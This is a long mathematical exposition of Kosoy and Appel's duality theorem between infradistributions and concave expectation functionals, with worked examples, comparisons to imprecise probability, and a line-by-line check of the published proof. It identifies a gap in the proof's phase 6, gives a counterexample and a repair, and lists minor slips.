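Over the unit square, the graph of h has two flat pieces that meet in a fold along the line 3x + y = 2. Both expressions equal 2/3 at (1/2, 1/2), which lies on this line. At the corners of the square, h(0,0) = 0, h(1,0) = 2/3, h(0,1) = 1/2 and h(1,1) = 1. The average of h(1,0) and h(0,1) is 7/12, which is less than h(1/2, 1/2) = 8/12, as concavity requires. As x and y increase together from 0, h increases at a rate of 4/3 up to the fold and 2/3 after it. The steeper rate equals the largest mass of a minimal point.

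Each pair (m, b) defines an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), f ↦ m(f) + b. In the example, its graph is a plane over the square. The formula in Theorem 5 puts a pair in H exactly when its plane lies on or above the graph of h. The theorem is that a concave function and the set of all planes on or above its graph determine each other.

### From the set to the functional

Most parts of Theorem 4 take a line or two to prove. For any pair in H and any weight p between 0 and 1, the pair's value at pf + (1−p)g is p times its value at f plus 1−p times its value at g, so it is at least p·h(f) + (1−p)·h(g). Since this holds for every pair, it holds for the infimum, so h is concave. This argument doesn't use the convexity of H, which is assumed only so that the set recovered from h is H itself.

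h is monotone because the minimal points alone determine it, and their measures are non-negative. Raising f therefore can't lower m(f) + b for any of them. If their masses are at most λ₀, then changing f by at most ε changes each m(f) + b by at most λ₀ε, so their infimum, h(f), also changes by at most λ₀ε.

Upper completeness is why f must stay within [0,1]. If f(x) > 1 for some x, adding the sa-measure c(−δₓ, 1) to a pair in H gives another pair in H and changes the value at f by c(1 − f(x)), which tends to −∞ as c grows. If f(x) < 0, adding (cδₓ, 0) has the same effect. Kosoy and Appel therefore extend h to all continuous functions by setting it to −∞ outside C(X,[0,1]).

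### Which linear functionals matter

The rest of the proof relies on the Hahn–Banach theorem, which supplies a continuous linear functional φ. But the functional h only records values of the form m(f) + b. Theorem 1 of Kosoy and Appel connects the two: if φ is non-negative on every sa-measure, then there are a number c ≥ 0 and a function f in C(X,[0,1]) such that

φ(m, b) = c(m(f) + b) for every pair.

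With two outcomes, this follows from four inequalities. Let φ(p, q; b) = αp + βq + γb. The pairs (1, 0; 0), (0, 1; 0), (−1, 0; 1) and (0, −1; 1) generate all the sa-measures, and φ is non-negative on them exactly when α ≥ 0, β ≥ 0, γ ≥ α and γ ≥ β. If γ = 0, then α and β are also 0. Otherwise α/γ and β/γ lie in [0,1], and they are the two values of f.

The general proof is similar. Let c = φ(0, 1). For every non-negative measure m, both (m, 0) and (−m, m(1)) are sa-measures, so 0 ≤ φ(m, 0) ≤ c·m(1). If c = 0, then φ(m, 0) = 0 for every non-negative measure m. Every signed measure is the difference of two non-negative measures, so φ is zero on all pairs. If c > 0, define f(x) = φ(δₓ, 0)/c. The inequalities give 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1. When xₙ tends to x, the point masses at xₙ converge weakly to the point mass at x, so f is continuous.

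We still need to check that φ(m, 0) = c·m(f) for every signed measure m. This holds for point masses by the definition of f, and so for finite combinations of them. Any signed measure is a weak limit of such combinations, because we can cut X into small pieces and gather the mass of each piece at a single point. Both sides are weakly continuous in m, so they agree for every signed measure.

"Continuous" must mean continuous in the weak topology here. On X = [0,1], the functional (m, b) ↦ m({1}) + b is non-negative on every sa-measure and continuous in the total variation norm. The only f that could represent it is 1 at the point 1 and 0 everywhere else, and that function is not continuous.

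### Different sets disagree on some function

If A and B are different nonempty, closed, convex, upper-complete sets of sa-measures, then their expectation functionals differ (Corollary 1 of Kosoy and Appel). To prove this, we can assume, swapping A and B if necessary, that some M is in A but not in B. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, some weakly continuous linear functional φ has a value at M strictly below its infimum over B. As in the earlier argument about upper completions, φ cannot be negative on any sa-measure, so Theorem 1 applies and φ(m, b) = c(m(f) + b). The constant c is positive, because otherwise φ would be zero everywhere and could not separate M from B. Dividing by c shows that the value of M at f is strictly below the infimum over B. The infimum over A is no greater than the value of M, so the two expectation functionals differ at f.

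For example, let A be the running example's infradistribution and let B be the upper completion of (5/6, 1/2; 0) alone. The pair (1/3, 1/3; 1/3) is in A but not in B. The two sets give a function (x, y) different worst cases exactly when 3x + y > 2. For the function (1, 1), the worst case is 1 over A and 4/3 over B.

By Theorem 3, two closed convex sets with different minimal points have different expectations at some f, even if the sets are not upper-complete. Upper completion changes neither the minimal points nor the expectations, so the two upper completions are different sets. If they are closed, Corollary 1 applies to them.

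The bounds used earlier to find minimal points show that the upper completion is closed. If a pair (m, b) is a sum of two sa-measures, then b and m(1) + b bound the masses and numbers of both parts. So, for any R, the points of the upper completion with b and m(1) + b at most R are sums of points from two compact sets. The set of all such sums is compact and therefore closed. Every limit point of the upper completion has b and m(1) + b below some R, so it also belongs to the upper completion.

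Closedness also completes the earlier proof of Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2, that the upper completion of a closed convex set is the largest set with the same expectations.

### Recovering the set from the functional

For a signed measure m, let

b\*(m) = the supremum of h(f) − m(f) over all f in C(X,[0,1]).

b\*(m) is the largest amount by which m(f) falls short of h(f), so it is the smallest b for which (m, b) is in H. The infradistribution H is the region on or above the graph of b\*.

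The function b\* is a convex conjugate, also known as a Legendre–Fenchel transform. For a function F on a vector space, the conjugate F\* assigns to each continuous linear functional φ the supremum of φ(v) − F(v) over all vectors v. *Enrichment and the Legendre–Fenchel Transform I* (Willerton, 2014) describes the transform in its "naivest form" as a duality between convex functions on a space and convex functions on its dual, the space of linear functionals. Here the space is C(X), and by the Riesz representation theorem its dual consists of the finite signed measures. Since h is concave, Kosoy and Appel conjugate the convex function F(f) = −h(−f), with F(f) = +∞ if −f takes values outside [0,1]. Then F\*(m) is the supremum of m(f) + h(−f) over all f, and replacing f with −f turns this into b\*(m).

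The example shows how the numbers b come back out of h. For m = (5/6, 1/2),

h(x, y) − m(f) = min(0, (2 − 3x − y)/6).

The supremum is 0, so b\* = 0. For m = (1/3, 1/3), the difference is min((3x + y)/6, 1/3). It reaches 1/3 once 3x + y is at least 2, so b\* = 1/3. The midpoint of these two measures is (7/12, 5/12), and there the difference is

min((3x + y)/12, (4 − 3x − y)/12).

As 3x + y increases, one expression rises and the other falls. They meet on the fold, where 3x + y = 2 and both equal 1/6. So b\* = 1/6, the average of 0 and 1/3, and the formula recovers the midpoint of the segment as well as its ends.

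The whole infradistribution can be written out in the same way. For any measure (p, q), h − m is flat on each side of the fold, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of one of the two pieces. These corners are the four corners of the square and the two ends of the fold, (2/3, 0) and (1/3, 1), where h is 5/9 and 7/9. This gives

b\*(p, q) = max(0, 2/3 − p, 1/2 − q, 1 − p − q, 5/9 − 2p/3, 7/9 − p/3 − q),

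and H is the solution set of six linear inequalities. For instance, when p = q = 0 the largest of the six is 1, so (0, 0; 1) is in H but (0, 0; 0.9) is not.

### The return trip

Now we start with a functional h and define H by the formula in Theorem 5. Several of the required conditions follow immediately. Since h is never greater than 1, H contains (0, 1) and is therefore nonempty. Every member (m, b) of H is an sa-measure because m(f) + b ≥ h(f) ≥ 0 for every f. H is closed and convex because it is an intersection of closed half-spaces, one for each f. Adding an sa-measure to a member never lowers the value m(f) + b for any f, so H is upper-complete.

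The main thing to prove is that the expectation functional of H is no larger than h. It is at least h because, by definition, every pair in H has a value of at least h(f) at f. For equality, we also need pairs in H whose values at f come arbitrarily close to h(f).

Kosoy and Appel get this from the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, by which conjugating a function F twice returns F if F is convex, proper and lower semicontinuous. Proper means that F is never −∞ and not everywhere +∞. Lower semicontinuous means that the points on or above the graph of F form a closed set. The corresponding condition for h is upper semicontinuity, which means that the points on or below its graph form a closed set. A continuous h on the closed set C(X,[0,1]) satisfies this condition.

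The part of Fenchel–Moreau that the duality needs has a short proof. Take a function f₀ in C(X,[0,1]) and a number r > h(f₀). The set of all points (f, t) with t ≤ h(f) is closed and convex and does not contain (f₀, r), so some hyperplane strictly separates the set from that point. The hyperplane cannot be vertical, because the set contains (f₀, h(f₀)), directly below (f₀, r). So it is the graph of a continuous affine function that is above h everywhere on C(X,[0,1]) and below r at f₀. By the Riesz theorem, this function has the form m(f) + b, and (m, b) is a pair in H whose value at f₀ is less than r. Since r can be arbitrarily close to h(f₀), the infimum of the values at f₀ over all pairs in H is h(f₀), though no pair need attain it, as the square-root example showed.

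Without semicontinuity, converting h to H and back may not recover h. Let X be a single point, with h(0) = 0 and h(t) = 1 for every t > 0. This function is concave, monotone and normalized, but it jumps at 0. Every pair (λ, b) in H satisfies λt + b ≥ 1 for every t > 0, and letting t shrink to 0 gives b ≥ 1. The functional recovered from H therefore equals 1 at t = 0, whereas h(0) = 0.

In the other direction, we start with an infradistribution H₀, take its expectation functional h, and form H from h. Every pair in H₀ satisfies the inequalities that define H, so H contains H₀. Both sets have h as their expectation functional, so they are equal by Corollary 1.

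Neither round trip uses monotonicity or uniform continuity, so the same arguments give a one-to-one correspondence between all nonempty, closed, convex, upper-complete sets of sa-measures and all non-negative, concave, upper semicontinuous functions on C(X,[0,1]). (In that generality (0, 1) may not belong to H, but the separation argument still shows that H is nonempty.) Even h(f) = inf_n n·f(1/n), the previous section's example of a functional that is not uniformly continuous, corresponds to exactly one such set. The remaining conditions restrict this correspondence to infradistributions. Uniform continuity and normalization carry over from h to H immediately, because h is the expectation functional of H.

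### Removing the negative part

To finish Theorem 5, we have to show that the minimal points of H are a-measures. This is where monotonicity comes in. Take any pair (m, b) in H and write m = m₊ − m₋, where m₊ and m₋ are its positive and negative parts, both counted as non-negative measures. Replace the pair with

(m₊, b − N(m)).

Since b is at least N(m), the new pair is an a-measure. The old pair is the new pair plus (−m₋, N(m)), which is an sa-measure, so the old pair lies above the new one. If the new pair is still in H, no pair with a negative part can be minimal.

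In the running example, (1, −1/4; 3/4) belongs to H. Its negative mass is 1/4, so the replacement is (1, 0; 1/2). The old pair has the value x − y/4 + 3/4 and the new one has the value x + 1/2, which is lower unless y = 1. The new value is still at least h(x, y) because it equals the old pair's value at (x, 1). That value is at least h(x, 1) because the old pair is in H, and h(x, 1) is at least h(x, y) because h is monotone.

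The general argument also raises f to 1 wherever m is negative, but it does so approximately, because f has to stay continuous. For any ε > 0, there is a continuous function g with values in [0,1] such that m(g) < −N(m) + ε. It is close to 1 on most of the negative mass and close to 0 on most of the positive mass. Let k be the larger of f and g at each point. Then

h(f) ≤ h(k) ≤ m₊(k) − m₋(k) + b.

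Since k ≤ f + g and k ≥ g, the right-hand side is at most m₊(f) + m₊(g) − m₋(g) + b. This equals m₊(f) + m(g) + b, which is less than m₊(f) + b − N(m) + ε. Since ε was arbitrary, the new pair's value at f is at least h(f), and the new pair is in H.

If h is not monotone, this replacement can fall below h. The previous section's example, h(f) = 2f(0) − 0.5f(1) + 0.5, comes from the single pair (2δ₀ − 0.5δ₁, 0.5). The replacement would be (2δ₀, 0), which gives 0 at the zero function, where h is 0.5.

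Negative parts arise only because the functions have bounded values. Let X be a single point and h(t) = t. On [0,1], the line 2 − t lies above h although it slopes downwards, so the pair (−1, 2) belongs to H. If h(t) = t on the whole real line, the line 2 − t is below h whenever t exceeds 1. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) leads readers through a version of the theorem in which f can be any continuous function and the functional is concave, monotone, non-negative at 0 and Lipschitz with constant 1. A reader's solution in the comments shows that every affine function above such a functional must be monotone, because if it decreased as f increased in some direction, it would eventually fall below the functional. Every pair in the set is therefore already an a-measure. The exercise version is a good way to learn the idea, but it omits the step of replacing pairs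 that have negative parts, which the theorem for [0,1]-valued functions requires.

The remaining claim in Theorem 5, that the minimal points have bounded mass when h is Lipschitz, requires the longest argument in the published proof.

### What the number b adds to lower expectations

A similar duality was already central to the theory of imprecise probability. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (Škulj, 2025) states it for a finite set of outcomes. A credal set determines a lower expectation, which assigns to each function its smallest expected value under any distribution in the set. The lower expectation also determines the credal set, which consists of all distributions that give every function f an expected value at least as large as its lower expectation. This is the formula in Theorem 5 with b fixed at 0 and m restricted to probability distributions.

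Peter Walley's theory derives the same sets from betting prices. A gamble is an uncertain payoff, and its lower prevision is the highest price at which an agent would buy it. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, explains that each price sets a linear constraint, which requires the gamble's expected value to be at least that price. The distributions that satisfy all the constraints form a closed convex set. (Walley also allows distributions that are only finitely additive, so his gambles need not be continuous.) Minimizing expected value over this set gives a lower expectation for every gamble, including those the agent has not priced.

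If the set is empty, the prices incur a sure loss: the agent would pay more for some finite collection of gambles than the collection could return. If the set is nonempty but the minimum for some gamble is higher than its stated price, the prices are incoherent, because the agent's other prices already justify paying more for that gamble. The prices are coherent exactly when each one equals the minimum over the set. Coherence therefore characterizes the functionals that come from sets in Walley's theory, as concavity, monotonicity and normalization do in the duality theorem.

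Coherence is the stricter requirement. In Troffaes's example, a coin has a probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.7. If a gamble pays x on heads and y on tails, its lower expectation is

min(0.28x + 0.72y, 0.7x + 0.3y).

Both expressions are weighted averages of x and y, so a sure payment of t is worth t, and the fold lies along the line x = y. In the running example, the fold crosses that line at (1/2, 1/2), so the value of a sure payment of t changes slope at t = 1/2. As the previous section showed, no set of measures can produce this change in slope without the number b.

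In the running example, h ranks complete plans, each of which also pays 0.5 if the outcome is c. It does not price bets that the agent could hold together. If its values were betting prices, the agent would pay h(1,0) = 2/3 for a bet on a and h(0,1) = 1/2 for a bet on b, a total of 7/6 for a return of exactly 1, which is a sure loss. Before the observation, the plan that pays 1 on a and nothing on b has a worst case of 0.5, and the plan that pays 1 on b and nothing on a has a worst case of 0.4. Together the two plans would pay 1 for certain, which is more than 0.9, so there is no sure loss. The normalized values 2/3 and 1/2 come from subtracting the guaranteed 0.1 from each plan's worst case and dividing by 0.6, and after that subtraction it no longer makes sense to add them.

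For a crisp infradistribution, b\*(μ) is the total variation distance from μ to the credal set. A distribution μ paired with a number b lies in the upper completion exactly when (μ − ν, b) is an sa-measure for some ν in the credal set. This requires b to be at least the negative mass N(μ − ν), which equals the total variation distance between μ and ν. In the coin example, heads with probability 0.2 is outside the permitted range by 0.08, so the pair (0.2, 0.8; 0.08) belongs to the infradistribution but (0.2, 0.8; 0) does not. None of these outside distributions affects the worst case, because a positive b makes a difference to h only at a minimal point, and every minimal point of a crisp infradistribution has b = 0.

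The extra generality makes a functional harder to interpret. If X is a single point, there is only one probability distribution on it, and the only lower expectation is h(t) = t. But every continuous, concave, increasing function from [0,1] to [0,1] with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 is an infradistribution over that point, including √t. An agent that uses √t has no uncertainty about the outcome, yet it values payoffs as a risk-averse agent would. By the duality theorem, some set of pairs represents h, but we can't tell from h alone whether its curvature comes from ignorance about the world, value carried over from excluded outcomes, or a preference for safe payoffs.

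## Does the published proof survive line-by-line checking?

The duality theorem is true for compact X, but the published proof has a gap. The proof that a Lipschitz functional gives a bounded infradistribution assumes that a certain function reaches its minimum, which it may not do when X is infinite. The general correspondence between infradistributions and functionals does not depend on this step, and a different argument proves the bounded case. Kosoy and Appel also argue with sequences in a topology where sequences are not always enough, and they make several smaller mistakes.

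We call a slip harmless if correcting it leaves the argument unchanged, repairable if the proof needs a new step but the result stands, and serious if a stated result is false. Checking Theorems 1 to 5 and their lemmas by hand revealed no serious slips.

### The step that fails

Kosoy and Appel divide the proof of Theorem 5 into six phases and call the last one the "greater nightmare". In that phase, they have to show that if h is Lipschitz with constant L, then every minimal point of H has mass at most L.

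The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a minimal point (m, b) has mass greater than L, and let φ be its affine function, f ↦ m(f) + b. The aim is to find a different affine function ψ with h ≤ ψ ≤ φ on C(X,[0,1]). The pair for ψ would then be in H and lie below (m, b), so (m, b) would not be minimal.

To find ψ, Kosoy and Appel start from a function f\* at which the graphs of φ and h touch, so that φ(f\*) = h(f\*). They take the region above the graph of φ and a cone that opens upwards from the touching point with sides of slope L. The convex hull of these two sets does not meet the region on or below the graph of h, so the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a hyperplane separating the hull from that region. This hyperplane is the graph of ψ, and it lies between h and φ. Since it passes through the tip of the cone without entering the cone, its slope is at most L in every direction. The slope of φ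 is greater than L, so ψ and φ are different.

The argument works if f\* exists. The proof justifies its existence by claiming that otherwise one could shift φ down until it touched h, which would lower b and contradict minimality. Minimality does imply that the gap φ(f) − h(f) has infimum 0, because if the infimum were some ε > 0, the pair (m, b − ε) would also be in H. But a positive function can have infimum 0 without reaching it, as 1/t does for t > 0, so minimality alone does not establish that f\* exists.

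If X has k points, C(X,[0,1]) is the k-dimensional cube, which is compact, so the continuous function φ − h reaches its minimum and phase 6 is sound. If X is infinite, C(X,[0,1]) is not compact. For example, let X consist of the numbers 1, 2, 3, … and a limit point ∞. For each n, take the function that is 1 at n and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these functions are at distance 1, so no subsequence converges.

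### A minimal point that never touches

The same space X provides a counterexample. A function f on X is continuous exactly when f(n) tends to f(∞). Let

p = (δ_∞, 1/2)

q_n = ((1 − 1/n)δ_∞ + (1/n)δ_n, 1/2 − 1/(2n)) for n = 1, 2, 3, …

Moving mass 1/n from ∞ to n and lowering b by 1/(2n) turns p into q_n. For instance, q₁ = (δ₁, 0). The pairs q_n converge weakly to p. Let H be the upper completion of the closed convex hull of p and all the q_n.

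H is a bounded infradistribution. Every pair in the hull consists of a non-negative measure of mass 1 and a number b between 0 and 1/2. Upper completion adds no minimal points, so every minimal point of H is an a-measure of mass 1, and h is Lipschitz with constant 1. Normalization holds because q₁ has b = 0 and no pair in the hull has m(1) + b below 1.

**p is minimal.** Since p and the q_n together form a compact set, every point r of the closed convex hull is a weighted average of them, possibly of infinitely many. Let w_n be the weight on q_n, and let s be the sum of all the w_n/n, which is the total mass moved away from ∞. Then

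r = ((1 − s)δ_∞ + Σ (w_n/n)δ_n, 1/2 − s/2)

p − r = (sδ_∞ − Σ (w_n/n)δ_n, s/2).

The difference p − r has negative mass s but its number is only s/2, so it is an sa-measure only if s = 0, in which case r = p. Therefore p lies above no other point of the hull. If p lies above some point of H, that point lies above a point of the hull, which must be p. So p is minimal in H.

**The graphs never touch.** The value of p at f is f(∞) + 1/2. The value of q_n minus the value of p is

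(1/n)(f(n) − f(∞) − 1/2).

Because f is continuous, f(n) − f(∞) tends to 0, so q_n has a lower value than p once n is large enough. Therefore h(f) is strictly below the value of p for every f in C(X,[0,1]).

**The gap still has infimum 0.** Let f_N be 1 at the points 1, …, N and 0 at all later points and at ∞. At f_N, p has value 1/2, and q_n has value 1/2 + 1/(2n) if n ≤ N and 1/2 − 1/(2n) if n > N. The lowest of these values is that of q_{N+1}, so the gap at f_N is 1/(2(N + 1)), which tends to 0 as N grows. Shifting p down by any positive amount therefore takes it out of H, even though p never touches h.

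As N grows, f_N converges pointwise to the function that is 1 at every finite n and 0 at ∞. At this limit, p would equal 1/2 and each q_n would exceed 1/2, so the graphs would touch. But the limit is discontinuous, so it is not in C(X).

The same construction works in every infinite compact metric space, because each contains a sequence of distinct points that converges to some other point. Replacing 1, 2, 3, … with this sequence and ∞ with its limit gives a minimal point that never touches h. For compact metric spaces X, the inference from "minimal" to "touching" is therefore valid exactly when X is finite.

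The mass of p is exactly L, whereas phase 6 covers only minimal points with mass greater than L. The theorem is true, so no such points exist, and no example could refute the claim that phase 6 is meant to prove. But the published reason for touching doesn't use mass. The same reasoning gives a false conclusion when applied to p, so it can't justify the step.

Nobody seems to have reported this problem. The comments under the post that states the theorem discuss the sign convention for negative mass, the definition of a positive functional, the need for signed measures, typos, and problems in decision theory. Appel's notes on the post record the change to weak convergence and a later result about uniform continuity. A later post withdraws some claims about the topology of inframeasures, but those claims are not from the post that states the theorem.

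### A proof of the bound without a touching point

The published proof uses a cone at one touching point to limit the slope of ψ. Cones at every point of the graph of h can do the same job. Extend h to the whole of C(X) by setting

ĥ(f) = the supremum of h(g) − L‖f − g‖ over all g in C(X,[0,1]),

where ‖f − g‖ is the largest difference between f and g at any point of X. The region below the graph of ĥ is what one gets by hanging a downward cone with sides of slope L from each point of the graph of h.

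This extension has the properties needed:

- It agrees with h on C(X,[0,1]). Taking g = f gives h(f), and no other g gives more, because h is Lipschitz with constant L.
- It is finite, and it is Lipschitz with constant L on the whole of C(X).
- It is concave. Suppose g₁ comes close to the supremum for f₁ and g₂ does so for f₂. Then pg₁ + (1−p)g₂ is a permitted choice of g for pf₁ + (1−p)f₂. Since h is concave and distances satisfy the triangle inequality, its value is at least the weighted average of the other two.

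Now suppose a pair (m, b) satisfies m(f) + b ≥ ĥ(f) for every f in C(X), not just for functions with values in [0,1]. Since ĥ(0) = h(0) = 0, the Lipschitz condition gives ĥ(tf) ≥ −Lt‖f‖ for every t > 0. So

t·m(f) + b ≥ −Lt‖f‖.

Dividing by t and letting t tend to infinity gives m(f) ≥ −L‖f‖. The same holds for −f, so |m(f)| ≤ L‖f‖ for every f. The positive and negative masses of m therefore add up to at most L.

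If X is a single point and h(t) = t, then L = 1, and ĥ(t) is t up to t = 1 and 2 − t after that. The line 3t lies on or above h on [0,1], so (3, 0) belongs to H. But at t = −1 the line is at −3 and ĥ is at −1, so the line is too steep to stay above the extension. The line 2 − t lies on or above ĥ everywhere. Its pair, (−1, 2), has a small enough total mass but is not an a-measure, so the proof must also handle negative parts.

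Since ĥ is concave and continuous, the separation argument from the previous section applies to it. For each f in C(X,[0,1]), there are pairs in H that lie above ĥ and whose values at f come arbitrarily close to ĥ(f) = h(f). Removing the negative part of such a pair (m, b) gives (m₊, b − N(m)), which is an a-measure with mass at most L. As the previous section showed, the new pair is also in H, because h is monotone, and its value is no higher than that of (m, b) at any function in C(X,[0,1]).

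Let K be the set of all a-measures in H with mass at most L. K is closed and convex, and the argument just given shows that its expectation functional is h. The upper completion of K is closed and has the same functional as H, so it equals H by Corollary 1. Every minimal point of H is therefore a point of K plus an sa-measure. The sa-measure must be zero because the point is minimal, so the point is in K and has mass at most L. This proves the bounded half of Theorem 5.

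A shorter version also stays closer to phase 6. Let φ be the affine function of any minimal point of H. The region strictly below the graph of ĥ is open and convex, and it is disjoint from the region on or above the graph of φ over C(X,[0,1]). The Hahn–Banach theorem gives a hyperplane that separates them. It can't be vertical, because ĥ is finite on the whole of C(X), so it is the graph of an affine function ψ, with ψ ≥ ĥ everywhere and ψ ≤ φ on C(X,[0,1]). The pair belonging to ψ is in H, and the minimal point lies above it, so the two are equal. Since ψ ≥ ĥ everywhere, the positive and negative masses of that pair's measure add up to at most L.

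This version replaces the published sets and their convex hull with two simple regions, and needs neither a touching point nor Corollary 1. For the pair p in the counterexample, ψ can only be φ, and the proof then gives the correct bound that p has mass at most 1.

The gap in phase 6 can be repaired, although the repair replaces most of the phase. The gap has little effect on later results. For example, Kosoy and Appel use the bounded half of Theorem 5 to show that the pushforward of a bounded infradistribution is bounded. This also follows without the theorem, because pushing a measure forward preserves its mass, and every minimal point of the pushforward is the image of a minimal point of the original set.

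### When sequences are not enough

Three early lemmas supply the closed and compact sets that the rest of the proof uses. Lemma 0 states that the sa-measures form a closed set. Lemma 1, the Compactness Lemma, states that the sa-measures whose positive mass and number b stay below given bounds form a compact set. Lemma 2 states that the upper completion of a closed set is closed.

Kosoy and Appel prove all three by taking a sequence and examining its limit. In a metric space this is enough to show that a set is closed or compact. But if X is infinite, no metric gives the weak topology on the space of all finite signed measures, and a set can then contain the limit of every convergent sequence of its points without being closed.

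For example, let X again consist of 1, 2, 3, … and ∞. Let S be the set of signed measures m with |m({k})| ≥ k for at least one finite k. Each such m puts at least one unit of positive or negative mass on the point 1, or at least two units on the point 2, and so on.

S contains the limit of every convergent sequence in S. By the uniform boundedness principle, the members of a weakly convergent sequence have bounded total mass, so infinitely many of them satisfy |m({k})| ≥ k for the same k. The function that is 1 at k and 0 elsewhere is continuous, so the limit satisfies this inequality too. The zero measure is not in S, so no sequence in S converges to it.

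But the zero measure belongs to the weak closure of S. A weak neighbourhood of zero restricts m(f) for only finitely many functions f₁, …, f_r. For signed measures m supported on the points 1, …, r + 1, the conditions m(f₁) = … = m(f_r) = 0 are r linear equations in the r + 1 point masses, so some nonzero m satisfies them. Every multiple of this m is in the neighbourhood, and large enough multiples are in S. So S contains the limit of every convergent sequence in it but is not closed.

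The published arguments therefore show only that the sets in Lemmas 0 and 2 contain the limits of their convergent sequences, whereas the Hahn–Banach theorem requires the sets to be topologically closed. Sets like S cannot occur among sa-measures. In S, large positive and negative masses cancel in every m(f) used to define the neighbourhood, but in an sa-measure b must be at least as large as the total negative mass.

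Lemma 0 can be proved without sequences. A pair (m, b) is an sa-measure exactly when m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every f in C(X,[0,1]). For each f, the pairs satisfying this inequality form a closed half-space in the weak topology. The set of sa-measures is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is closed.

For Lemma 1, let |m| be the sum of the positive and negative masses of m. In an sa-measure, the negative mass is at most b, so

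|m| = m(1) + 2N(m) ≤ m(1) + 2b.

Bounds on m(1) and b thus bound the whole measure. By the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, the signed measures with |m| ≤ R form a weakly compact set. The bound on positive mass in Lemma 1 is also a closed condition, because m has positive mass at most λ exactly when m(f) ≤ λ for every f in C(X,[0,1]). The set in Lemma 1 is a closed subset of a compact set, so it is compact.

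The same bound justifies using sequences elsewhere. As X is a compact metric space, C(X) has a countable dense subset f₁, f₂, f₃, …. On the measures with |m| ≤ R, the weak topology comes from the metric

d(m, m′) = Σ 2⁻ᵏ |m(f_k) − m′(f_k)| / (1 + ‖f_k‖).

To test whether a set of sa-measures is closed, it is enough to check near each possible limit point (m, b). The sa-measures (m′, b′) near (m, b) have m′(1) and b′ below a common bound, so they lie in a region where this metric works and sequences are enough to test closure. With this addition, the arguments for Lemmas 1 and 2 are valid.

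Lemma 2 also contains a calculation that uses a distance and a norm on pairs. These symbols are probably left over from an earlier version of the post, which defined convergence by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance. The total variation norm would not work in their place, because a weakly convergent sequence need not converge in that norm. The calculation is meant to show that if two sequences of pairs converge, their sums converge to the sum of the limits. This is immediate because addition is continuous in the weak topology, so the proof does not need the calculation.

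The proof of Lemma 1 has a subtler but harmless slip. It splits each measure into its positive and negative parts, finds a subsequence along which both converge, and treats the limits as the two parts of the limiting measure. They may not be, because positive and negative mass can cancel in the limit. For example, on [0,1], the measures δ_{1/n} − δ₀ all have positive mass 1 but converge weakly to zero, which has positive mass 0. The lemma still holds because the positive part of a limit never exceeds the limit of the positive parts, so the bound on positive mass carries over.

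### Missing steps elsewhere

Phases 5 and 6 both rely on a rule from phase 4, that if an affine function ψ other than φ satisfies h ≤ ψ ≤ φ on C(X,[0,1]), then φ comes from a non-minimal point. The argument in phase 4 is only for the converse, that if a point is not minimal, some other affine function lies between h and the point's own affine function. The rule is still true. Since ψ ≤ φ, the pair belonging to φ − ψ has a non-negative value at every f in C(X,[0,1]), so it is an sa-measure by the half-space description used for Lemma 0. It is nonzero because ψ and φ differ. The pair belonging to φ is therefore the pair belonging to ψ, which is in H, plus a nonzero sa-measure, so it is not minimal. The missing argument is short, but the proof that minimal points are a-measures depends on it.

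Phase 1 has a similar problem with quantifiers. Proposition 2 describes the upper completion of B as the set of pairs M such that, for every positive functional, some pair in B has a value no higher than M's. Phase 1 replaces this with the condition that M's value is at least the infimum over B. The two conditions can differ for a given function when no pair in B attains the infimum. In the square-root example, h(0) = 0, but every pair in H has b > 0, so at the zero function the first condition rules out b = 0 and the second allows it.

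The two conditions define the same set once they apply to all functions together, and the proof of Proposition 2 already contains the reason. If M is outside the upper completion, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a functional whose value at M is strictly below its infimum over B, so M also fails the infimum condition. Stating Proposition 2 with the infimum from the start is enough, and the same proof establishes it.

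The proof of Theorem 1 ends by replacing φ(m, 0) with the integral of φ(δₓ, 0) against m. Linearity alone justifies this step only when m is a finite combination of point masses. The approximation argument in the previous section extends the step to every signed measure, so this gap can also be repaired.

The false assumption behind phase 6 also appears in phase 5, which starts with an affine function φ whose measure has a negative part and includes the claim that some f minimizes φ. This can fail on the space 1, 2, 3, …, ∞ with the measure δ_∞ − Σ 2⁻ⁿδ_n. The integrals of continuous functions with values in [0,1] against this measure have infimum −1, but only a function equal to 1 at every finite n and 0 at ∞ would attain it, and that function is not continuous. The rest of phase 5 needs only functions that come within ε of the infimum, which always exist, so deleting the claim is enough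 to fix it.

### Harmless slips

Kosoy and Appel justify applying the Hahn–Banach theorem to sets of pairs by writing that "Banach spaces are locally convex". The theorem requires local convexity, but the space of signed measures with the weak topology is not a Banach space. It is one under the total variation norm, but using that norm would break the proof, because Theorem 1 can fail for a functional that is continuous only in that norm, as the previous section's example on [0,1] showed. The correct justification is that the weak topology is locally convex because the quantities |m(f)| define it. In phase 6, the proof applies Hahn–Banach to C(X) paired with the real numbers, which is a Banach space.

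Theorem 5 also introduces h as a function from C(X) to the real numbers, then requires it to equal −∞ outside C(X,[0,1]). A reader will see that −∞ is an additional value and that the continuity conditions apply only on C(X,[0,1]). In a proof assistant, a formalization has to declare h either on C(X,[0,1]) with real values or on all of C(X) with extended real values. The previous section's formulas take every supremum over C(X,[0,1]), so they work with the first choice and never subtract infinities.

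The remaining slips are mostly errors of typing or reference.

| Place | Slip | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | The number in a combined pair appears as ab + ab′ | It should be ab + a′b′ |
| Proposition 2 | The proof cites the Compactness Lemma for the closedness of the upper completion | The right reference is Lemma 2 |
| Lemma 3 | The same positive mass appears twice in an inequality | One of the two should be the positive mass of the added sa-measure |
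| Theorem 4, proof sketch | h(f) = ∞ outside C(X,[0,1]) | The value is −∞ |
| Theorem 5, as stated with its proof | The range of f is "not an element of" [0,1] | It should be "not a subset of" |
| Phase 6 | The proof divides by the distance between f′ and f\*, which can be 0 | The case f′ = f\* needs its own line |

Phase 6 contains a possible division by zero that is easy to miss on paper. The proof compares two points above C(X,[0,1]) and shows that the slope from one to the other is greater than L. This slope is a height difference divided by a multiple of the distance between f′ and f\*. If f′ = f\*, the second point is directly above the first, which is already above the graph of h, so the conclusion holds without any slope. A formal version of the published argument would have to treat this case separately, because Mathlib defines division of a real number by zero as 0, and the claimed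 inequality would become 0 > L, which is false.

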